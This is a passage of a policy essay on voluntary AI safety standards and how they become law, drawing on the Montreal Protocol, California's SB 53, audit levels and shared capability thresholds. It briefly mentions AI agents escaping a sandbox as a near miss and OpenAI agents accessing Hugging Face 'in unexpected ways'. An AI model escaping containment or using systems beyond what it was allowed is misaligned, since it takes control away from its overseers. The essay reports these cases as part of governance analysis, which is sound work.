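The evidence on late joiners is mixed. Later signatories of the White House commitments scored lower than earlier ones, mainly because of what kind of companies they were. For ISO 14001, Vidovic and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Michael Russo, which found that early adopters had lower emissions and that emissions fell the longer a plant had been certified. In Responsible Care, however, companies that joined after 1990 were much like the existing members. Wide adoption therefore doesn't guarantee that later signatories will comply as well as the first, but joining late doesn't necessarily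 mean that a company signed only for show.

In some ways, a small industry can regulate itself more easily than a large one. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's theory that large groups need sanctions to stop members from leaving the work to others. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the result to do most of the work themselves. People can also tell OpenAI from Anthropic, whereas polls in the 1980s showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A developer caught breaking its promises should therefore bear more of the reputational damage itself.

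It is harder, however, to find out whether AI developers do what they have signed. King and Lenox could study thousands of plants that were legally required to report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and no equivalent public inventory of dangerous incidents. Emissions also harm people gradually, so a company's yearly total is a fair measure of its conduct. Whether an AI developer has a serious accident in a given year might depend largely on luck, so its accident record is a less reliable measure of how careful it is.

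Reports of near misses, such as an agent that escapes from its sandbox but does no damage, would give researchers more data than disasters alone. The incident reports that the EU Code requires could help if the AI Office published enough detail to compare developers. But if only the companies that had signed a standard reported their near misses, they would look more dangerous than companies that did not. King and Lenox had the same worry about chemical companies, because members of Responsible Care might have seemed dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately.

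## Whether a weak standard leads to stronger rules or delays them

The chemical industry started Responsible Care, its voluntary safety programme, in 1989 and didn't add outside audits until 2005. People who favour a weak first version of an AI standard hope for faster progress. They expect members to tighten the rules as they gain experience, or legislators to turn them into law. Critics expect the standard to stay weak and to give legislators a reason not to regulate.

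### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

The best precedent for a modest start is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It grew out of a 1985 convention that promised research and cooperation but no cuts. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Protocol. It covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to hold their CFC use at its 1986 level from 1989, cut it by a fifth from 1993 and halve it from 1998. Halon use only had to stop growing. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply.

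Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because the chemicals last for decades and would have kept building up. But in London in June 1990, the members agreed to end all use of CFCs and most uses of halons by 2000, and added two widely used solvents to the list of controlled chemicals. They also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so the treaty gained important members while its rules became much stricter. In Copenhagen in 1992, members moved the CFC deadline up to 1996.

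Several conditions made this possible. The science became more alarming, and substitutes became available. In March 1988, days after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making the chemicals. It expected to sell the replacements, and a ban on CFCs would create a market for them. The ban on trade with non-members, which Barrett considers credible, gave countries a reason to join and stay.

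The negotiators had also planned for revision. The Protocol required members to review the cuts in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of members' consumption could tighten the cuts for any chemical already on the list. The change would bind every member without further ratification.

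The AI agreements lack most of these conditions. The White House Accord commits its signatories to regular meetings but sets no date for reviewing its terms and no voting rule for changing them. AI also has no close equivalent of the CFC substitutes, although individual safeguards may get cheaper. A new coolant could replace a CFC without harming the ozone layer, but a model that is very good at finding security flaws for defenders will usually be good at finding them for attackers.

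The Montreal Protocol on ozone shows that a modest start can lead to strong rules, but not that it usually does, because the Protocol is famous for having worked. The United Nations climate convention also started modestly, with no required cuts, and the Kyoto Protocol that followed it disappointed almost everyone.

### Starting small and strict

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend starting with the states that want the most cooperation. Those states write the agreement and admit others only as they become willing to accept it. If all states write it together, the reluctant ones keep its terms weak. An agreement that starts with the keenest states can end up with many members and still require more cooperation than one that included everyone from the start.

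The European Union grew roughly like this. Six countries founded its forerunners in the 1950s, and later applicants had to accept the existing body of law before joining.

An invented example shows why it matters whether a standard's rules are set before or after membership grows. Five developers would ideally require 30, 24, 18, 8 and 4 days of outside testing, and each prefers the number closest to its ideal. The first three found a standard and settle on 24 days by majority vote. Later, large customers start to insist on membership, and the other two developers join. Three of the five members would now prefer a lower number, but if any change needs four votes, the rule stays at 24 days.

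If all five had started together and needed everyone's consent, they would have begun at 4 days. The developer whose ideal is 8 days would then vote for an increase only if the new level were below 12 days. A voting rule that prevents developers from weakening a strict initial standard therefore also limits how far they can strengthen a mild one.

Starting with a strict standard works only if outsiders eventually want to join. If customers don't care about membership, the standard keeps its three members and its 24 days, and the other two developers carry on as before. Waiting for outsiders to join is also riskier with AI than with trade, because one of them could cause a disaster first.

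### From the Seoul promises to state law

At least one voluntary AI practice, publishing a safety framework, has become a legal requirement. In September 2025, sixteen months after the Seoul commitments, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Legislators noted in the act's findings that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The law came two years after Anthropic's first framework, a much shorter gap than in aviation.

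SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

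New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation to $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety measure, SB 315.

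The evidence from Europe is less clear. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promises can't have produced the law. They may have influenced the form of the Code of Practice, under which developers write a framework much like the ones they had already published.

California's law, SB 53, made a voluntary practice enforceable without making it much stricter. Each developer still writes its own framework and decides how much risk to accept, and it can revise the framework later if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. The blogger TheZvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. He takes this as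 a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real".

A year earlier, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that SB 53 passed because developers had shown its requirements to be workable, while sceptics can reply that it passed because it required so little. They may both be right. There is little evidence that voluntary promises led to the veto of SB 1047, since Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

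### Promises with an exit

Developers' own policies have also moved the other way. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

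The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but it still allows a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's blocked 20 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 50 per cent and still keep its commitment, provided it judged that overall risk would hardly rise. It might easily reach that judgement, because determined attackers could already use the competitor's model.

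The clause permits OpenAI to do less when another developer behaves badly, which makes it almost the reverse of a conditional commitment. If every large developer had such a clause, a single careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry. A shared standard could prevent this only if it required members to get the others' agreement before relaxing safeguards, and neither the Seoul text nor the Accord does.

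Legislatures can weaken laws too. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one that mainly requires giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), this happened after xAI and the US Justice Department had sued, but before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. A law is still harder to weaken than a company's policy, because a legislature has to hold a public vote, while a company can revise its policy overnight.

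### What the December dates add to the Accord

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September. It had gained several within ten weeks, which is at least progress.

The December statement also made the content slightly more specific. According to CNA, the internal controls should ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. *EUA*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, adds that each company will announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls in critical areas, including cyber and biological security. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. The Forum's members include Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, so its work could still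 affect them.

These dates are still weaker than the ones in the Montreal Protocol. A country that signed the Protocol knew how much CFC use it had to give up by 1993 and by 1998. The Accord's signatories know when they must have minimum standards, but nobody has announced what those standards must contain or set a later date for making them stricter. The dates would matter a good deal if the companies published their minimum standards in January and the Forum turned the best of them into a common requirement. If each company keeps its minimum to itself, the main gain will be an auditor at the companies that didn't already have one.

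### How a threatened law improves a voluntary offer

The Accord's signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, and National Law Review suggests that the Accord could therefore become a starting point for legislation. Congress could, for example, require the four layers and leave a regulator to set minimum standards for auditors' independence and methods. Economists have also studied the opposite possibility, in which companies adopt voluntary measures and no law follows.

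In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluting company that bargain while a law remains possible. The company compares the cost of a voluntary deal with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes, and the regulator compares the benefits in the same way. Voluntary measures are cheaper because the company can choose its own methods and no one pays to make and enforce a law, so the two sides can often reach a deal.

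A hypothetical law would require 20 days of outside testing for each model. Under the law, each day costs a developer $500,000, so full compliance costs $10 million per model. Under a voluntary deal, each day costs $400,000. Every day of testing benefits the public equally, and a deal ends the chance of a law. The table shows the range in which the two sides could agree.

| Chance that the law passes | Fewest days the regulator should accept | Most days the developer would offer |
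|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 18 | 22.5 |

A weak threat of legislation produces a weak agreement, while a strong one may lead the developer to offer more than the law would have required. Bargaining power determines where the agreement falls within the range both sides would accept. Segerson and Miceli therefore concluded that voluntary agreements could be good or bad for the environment, depending partly on the strength of the threat and on who has more bargaining power.

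The example's conclusion does not hold for safeguards that need a minimum strength. If tests shorter than 15 days miss the most dangerous capabilities, a guaranteed 12 days is useless, and a regulator would do better to refuse the deal and take an even chance of getting 20 days.

The regulator must also be able to promise that no law will follow, and nobody in the United States can promise that. A developer that makes a deal with the White House may still face new laws in California or New York, so it has less reason to offer much. That helps explain why the technology industry wants Congress to override state AI laws.

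### How a voluntary offer can prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) focuses on the public's decision to campaign for a law. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby, and they will do so only if the law would benefit them more than the campaign costs. Companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing just enough that it is no longer worthwhile.

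Suppose each day of testing is worth $1 million to the public, and a $6 million campaign would win a law requiring 20 days. The public would gain $14 million after paying for the campaign. If developers voluntarily provide 14 days, the law would add only six more, worth the same $6 million as the campaign costs, so no one starts the campaign. The public still gains $14 million, and the companies save the cost of six days' testing. Maxwell and colleagues worked out the conditions under which such self-regulation leaves both sides better off.

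They also found evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. Toxic emissions in the United States fell more where membership of conservation groups suggested that regulation was more likely.

However, companies can offer less when campaigning is harder. If a campaign cost $15 million, five days of testing would be enough to prevent it. The public must also know what it is getting, because developers could otherwise promise 14 days, deliver two and still prevent the campaign. The public would then receive $2 million worth of testing instead of the $14 million worth it could have won. False assurance is especially harmful here because it removes the pressure that would otherwise have produced a better rule. The case for letting voluntary standards stand in for a law therefore depends on how well someone checks that companies comply.

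### The Accord before and after the November elections

Both models would have predicted a modest text in September 2026. Two weeks before the signing, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. With little prospect of a federal law, the signatories had little reason to offer much and accepted an Accord that AI Central considered weaker than what any of them had publicly demanded.

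The threat of legislation grew after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that the results and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. The Accord's dates were added a month after the vote.

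This sequence fits the idea that companies offer more when a law becomes more likely. But it is only one case, and the administration may have wanted to show results for its own reasons. The new Democratic majorities also fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Democrats would need many Republican votes to pass a law that President Trump rejects.

There is little sign so far that the Accord has held back legislation. The leading House bill on frontier AI became stricter after the signing. The Accord could also shape expectations of reasonable conduct even without a new law, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

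The models also assume that companies would rather avoid a law, but several signatories have asked for one. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on using AI to build its successors, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the last element would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

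OpenAI published its own proposals hours later in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI wants common limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each new level of capability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt it competitively. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay relies on agreement among companies, gives governments no specific role and doesn't explain who would check compliance. Amodei's proposals instead rely on law.

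In June, OpenAI used voluntary commitments as an argument for federal legislation in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which lists them among the existing building blocks of a national system. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the blueprint to the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. At least one signatory of the early voluntary texts has thus presented them to legislators as preparation for a law, though this doesn't show that the law OpenAI had in mind would be demanding.

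Some legislators think even Amodei's proposals would be too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. If Congress passed a moderate law first, supporters of a ban might find it harder to keep people's attention.

### When a weak law displaces stronger ones

A weak federal law can also delay stronger rules by overriding state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Suppose a state requires yearly outside audits and Congress requires only a published framework. The state can keep requiring audits if the federal law sets a minimum standard, but not if it sets a maximum.

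Congress has gone back and forth over whether to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. A House draft in June 2026, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws for three years. The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

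After the elections, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve more protective state laws and override weaker ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new ones. She had not released the full text by late November.

Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum in most areas of AI safety, and he opposes letting compliance protect a company from lawsuits. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argues for a single national standard. At a panel covered in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he warned that inconsistent state rules could be particularly expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said at the same event that even a three-year freeze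 was too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Federal opposition can hinder a state bill even without a federal statute, as it did with Fiefia's own bill, HB 286. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed before the Accord, which came seven months later, so the Accord was not the obstacle. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

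### Do the leading developers write rules that keep others out?

Companies that already run expensive safeguards may want a law that makes competitors pay for the same ones. AI Central argues that the Accord prepares the way for such a law. If Congress codifies the four layers, the signatories will have written the rules and shown compliance before they take effect, while smaller developers and those that release their models openly will have to build the same safeguards from scratch.

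Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios column, quotes a similar charge by David Sacks. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, and says "big labs can absorb" its fixed costs. Fixed costs do favour large companies where a rule applies to everyone. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent at one that earns $50 million.

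The usual response is to exempt small companies, as most of the American measures do. California's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, as Utah's would have, so the same audit would cost a covered company at most 1 per cent of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which probably costs tens of millions of dollars in computing alone. Most of the small custom models that Sacks worries about would fall outside it. But the Act might cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue, and more companies will cross a fixed computing threshold as chips get cheaper.

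Exemptions reduce safety. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Legislators could not fully meet both the advocates' objection and Sacks's, because rules that covered these models would burden the companies he wants to protect.

Some rules that leading developers request would hurt them more than anyone else. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. That would slow the leading companies and help others catch up, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out. A requirement for audited safety reports is easier to explain as self-interest, because Anthropic already writes such reports.

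OpenAI's proposal deserves more suspicion for basing its capability thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI would have an advantage if its own measure were used to determine when its rivals must stop, even if it chose the measure in good faith.

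In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. This is a good reason to be careful about who writes the details, but not to reject every rule a leading developer supports. Legislators can use the developers' technical knowledge, which may not be available elsewhere, and still have someone else choose the thresholds, tests and auditors.

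## Designs meant to combine wide membership with strong protection

Negotiators don't have to give every member the same duties at the same time, although arguments that a stricter standard will lose members usually assume they do. They could set a low minimum and let members exceed it, delay a duty until a model becomes dangerous, or make each developer's promise depend on the others'. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, describes a school of treaty researchers who expect governments to adjust designs in such ways and think this can avoid a stark choice between strict treaties that many countries break and shallow ones that everyone keeps.

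### Different duties for different members

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the conflict between wide membership and strict commitments to the assumption that all members of a treaty must adopt the same policy. Suppose two committed countries and one reluctant country share a polluted sea. The reluctant country wants to keep polluting but doesn't want the other two to pollute more, so relaxing their limits would not attract it. A treaty could give it a higher limit than theirs, though still below its current pollution, and leave all three better off.

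In Gilligan's mathematical version, each country has a preferred level for its own pollution and wants everyone else's to be zero. A random draw picks one country to propose a separate limit for each country it invites. If any invited country refuses, no limits take effect and another draw follows. If a member later cheats, the rest go back to polluting freely for a while.

In one of his examples, four countries would each like to emit 1 unit of pollution, and a fifth would like to emit 2. The table compares a treaty that leaves out the heaviest polluter with one that includes it.

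| | Country that proposes the treaty | Each of three other countries | Heaviest polluter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the heaviest polluter | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

The five-country treaty results in over a third less pollution than the four-country one. Three of the members also accept much lower limits on their own pollution than before, in exchange for the heaviest polluter's reduction, which is worth a lot to them.

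A single limit for all five would be a weighted average of what each wants, and sometimes no single limit would satisfy everyone. Identical rules can even make the best performers worse. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. A minimum requirement avoids this because members can still exceed it.

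The heaviest polluter in the example would still rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that the treaty needs the agreement of every invited country, so a refusal only prolongs the talks while everyone pollutes freely. He recognises that real treaties usually take effect without all the relevant countries. AI standards do too, and the EU Code, for example, took effect without Meta.

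Separate terms also take more effort to negotiate. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier weigh this extra effort against the waste in a single agreement, which offers every country the same incentives whatever its costs. The extra work is probably manageable with only a handful of frontier developers. A bigger problem is that each developer would have a reason to exaggerate its costs to get an easier limit.

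The conflict between wide membership and strong protection may also be worse in a group's first agreement than in later ones. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the conflict is present in initial trade agreements among several states, because large groups have more varied preferences, but they expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements. AI developers are still negotiating their initial agreements.

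### When the least protected developer sets the danger

Gilligan's model adds up the harm from each country's pollution. Wide membership matters even more if only the highest level counts, as when thieves attack whichever developer has the weakest security. In his example, the highest level is 2 both without a treaty and under the four-country treaty, so by this measure that treaty would achieve nothing. The five-country treaty would lower it to 1.34.

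But the bargain would no longer attract the heaviest polluter. It agreed to cut its pollution in return for the others' cuts, which are worthless to it when its own pollution alone determines the harm. The other members would have to offer it something else. Developers could, for example, give a careless rival free security tools or persuade large customers to buy only from members.

Letting members accept different levels of protection eases the conflict between wide membership and strong protection for harms that add up across developers, such as everyday fraud. It does little for model theft, where a lenient limit for the least protected developer would set the level of danger for everyone. All members therefore need to meet the same minimum against theft, and the developer that finds this hardest has the same reasons to refuse as under any other uniform rule.

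### A common minimum with shared measurement

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible common minimum for the thresholds at which developers must strengthen their safeguards. At present, each developer sets its own thresholds and often uses private tests to decide whether a model has crossed them. Under the proposal, all developers would use the same test and the same minimum threshold, though any could act earlier. Developers with stricter thresholds would therefore lose nothing by signing, and more reluctant developers would know exactly what they were agreeing to.

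Two models from April 2026 illustrate the need for a shared cyber threshold, which would have applied to both. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability under its own framework, added safeguards and started a programme of vetted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any precautions were voluntary.

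Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should have to add safeguards once its model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's computer network with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this simulation to test successive models. No model completed all 32 steps within that budget before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview in six.

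A model crosses the threshold if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. With the statistical method Anterola and colleagues chose, a single success meets this condition, so more attempts make crossing more likely. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt has an 18 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. They therefore want the number of attempts, the budget and the software around the model fixed in advance. They warn that success rates keep rising with larger budgets, so a criminal who spends more might succeed with a model that did not cross the threshold in testing.

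To connect capabilities with harm, they use a simple formula for each type of attack:

expected yearly harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

The estimate for password theft by phishing assumes 80 million attacks a year without AI, a 10 per cent success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. It also assumes that a model like Mythos Preview would add 20 per cent more attacks, and that 12 per cent of these would succeed, causing another $19.2 billion of harm. Across ten types of attack, the estimated extra harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service.

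The total depends heavily on who can use the model. By the same method, the yearly harm would be about $136 billion if anyone could download the model, $39 billion if it were a public service with safety filters, and $0.3 billion if only vetted customers had access. These differences rest on the researchers' guesses about how well each restriction works. To replace the guesses, auditors would need to measure, for example, how often criminals pass identity checks.

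With these guesses, the calculation gives $49.9 billion of extra harm even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because most of the total comes from phishing and other simple crimes. Anterola and colleagues leave out how AI helps defenders, who may be best equipped against those crimes. They say their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures and would still mark the point at which models became able to carry out a complete attack alone. That is reasonable, but it means the formula can't show how much harm the threshold would prevent.

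Their work on biological weapons does not produce a usable threshold. An attacker must succeed at several stages, from planning to delivery, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If AI advice raises a novice's chance of making a sound plan from 40 to 80 per cent, and the chance of completing all the remaining stages is 1 in 10,000, the overall chance doubles, but only from 0.004 to 0.008 per cent. Anterola and colleagues caution that laboratory automation and other AI tools are starting to make some of the practical stages easier.

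Researchers can study cybercrime through millions of real incidents, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can check estimates of their success against experience. No existing test combines coverage of the whole process of an attack, independent validation and room for models to improve. Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a future threshold should require. Experts would estimate a model's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the results, the chance of success rose by more than an agreed factor, such as two. Most of that rise would have to come from the practical stages, because models already do very well on tests of planning. Expert estimates for those stages do not exist yet.

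Even a good test could leave room for dispute about results close to a threshold. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as people without it. With Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97. Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small enough for chance to explain these differences, so a threshold ratio of exactly two might separate models that are equally dangerous.

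For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues derive a minimum from the leading developers' existing policies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for "several months". If "several" means three, both involve the same extra progress:

- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress
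- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", so the proposed common threshold is a model that speeds up progress to five times the normal rate for at least three months.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, against 145 for the model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the earlier rate of 16.4 and well short of five times.

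This threshold shows how a common minimum can end up as weak as its weakest source. Progress at three times the normal rate, even if sustained for years, would meet Anthropic's doubling test but never reach the common threshold. The measure also lags, because a model's score shows how quickly its developer improved before that model was available to help. A developer could also lower the result by delaying a release. A gain of 30 points in 120 days is 5.6 times the normal rate, but the same gain in 150 days is only 4.5 times. OpenAI has argued that developers should have to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI, although it describes its own measurements as preliminary.

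Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber threshold as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". For example, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet an industry-wide minimum. Their thresholds also don't specify which safeguards a developer must add, so two companies could agree that their models had crossed the same threshold and still respond very differently. Developers that share a threshold therefore also need to share a minimum response.

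### Levels of audit and separate chapters

An audit standard can accommodate different developers by offering several levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four, called AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's own claims and examines more of the organisation.

"Frontier AI Auditing" describes four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. It recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, defined broadly as systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Level 2 is its near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

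Under a standard with levels, a smaller developer could join at level 1 without paying for the deeper audit that a leading company needs. If a bank or government department required level 2 from its suppliers, developers would also have a reason to move up. This design suits harms that add up across developers fairly well, because the most capable developers probably account for a larger share of the risk.

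Levels can also make a company look safer than it is. A developer audited at level 1 might advertise only that it had passed an independent audit, and few customers would know what level 1 meant. The level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so a careless developer could have a thorough level 2 audit and get a very bad report. Members of a standard would need to publish both the level and the main findings, although Brundage and colleagues would let companies remove sensitive details.

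Audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and recommend a separate body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They favour rules that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. These measures would make a low level more trustworthy, but they would also make joining more burdensome.

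Separate chapters address a different problem, in which a developer rejects a whole standard because it objects to one rule. Suppose a developer would gain 2 points by signing a safety chapter but lose 5 by signing a copyright chapter. It would refuse a text that combined them but accept the safety chapter alone, much as xAI did with the EU Code.

Letting developers choose which chapters to sign can reduce protection. Suppose a developer would lose 2 points by signing the safety chapter and gain 5 from a chapter that simplifies its legal duties. It would accept the two as a package, but if it could choose, it would sign only the legal chapter. Splitting a standard into chapters therefore works best when developers object mainly to something other than safety. A standard could also offer its most attractive chapter only to developers that sign the safety chapter, and leave the other chapters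 optional.

### Duties that wait for a dangerous capability

A standard can require expensive safeguards only from developers whose models have reached a dangerous level of capability. Developers further behind can sign early at little cost, and nobody pays to contain a model that can't do serious harm. A standard designed this way should be able to have both many members and strict rules.

A duty that applies only after a model crosses a threshold is easiest to promise before it is needed. Suppose a developer gains 3 points a year from membership, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its next model will trigger a duty that would lose it 20 points. The expected loss is 2 points, so the developer signs. If a model does cross the threshold, the developer would lose the full 20 points by staying but only 12 by leaving, 3 from lost membership and 9 from bad publicity. It therefore leaves just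 as the safeguard becomes necessary.

Developers can also escape a duty by changing the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed automated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold and the safeguards it would require. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 removed the category without setting either. That version also dropped the pause pledge. Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first Anthropic model to complete the 32-step attack.

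In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, if taken literally, would already cover Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It said that this reading did not match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the text. The wording may well have been poor, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a bad definition or avoiding an expensive duty, especially when the company makes the decision itself.

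Triggered duties sometimes work. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold for biological risk, but it applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. Both companies could have waited for proof. But the safeguards were a much lighter burden than a pause, so these examples are weak evidence of what a developer would do if the duty threatened its business.

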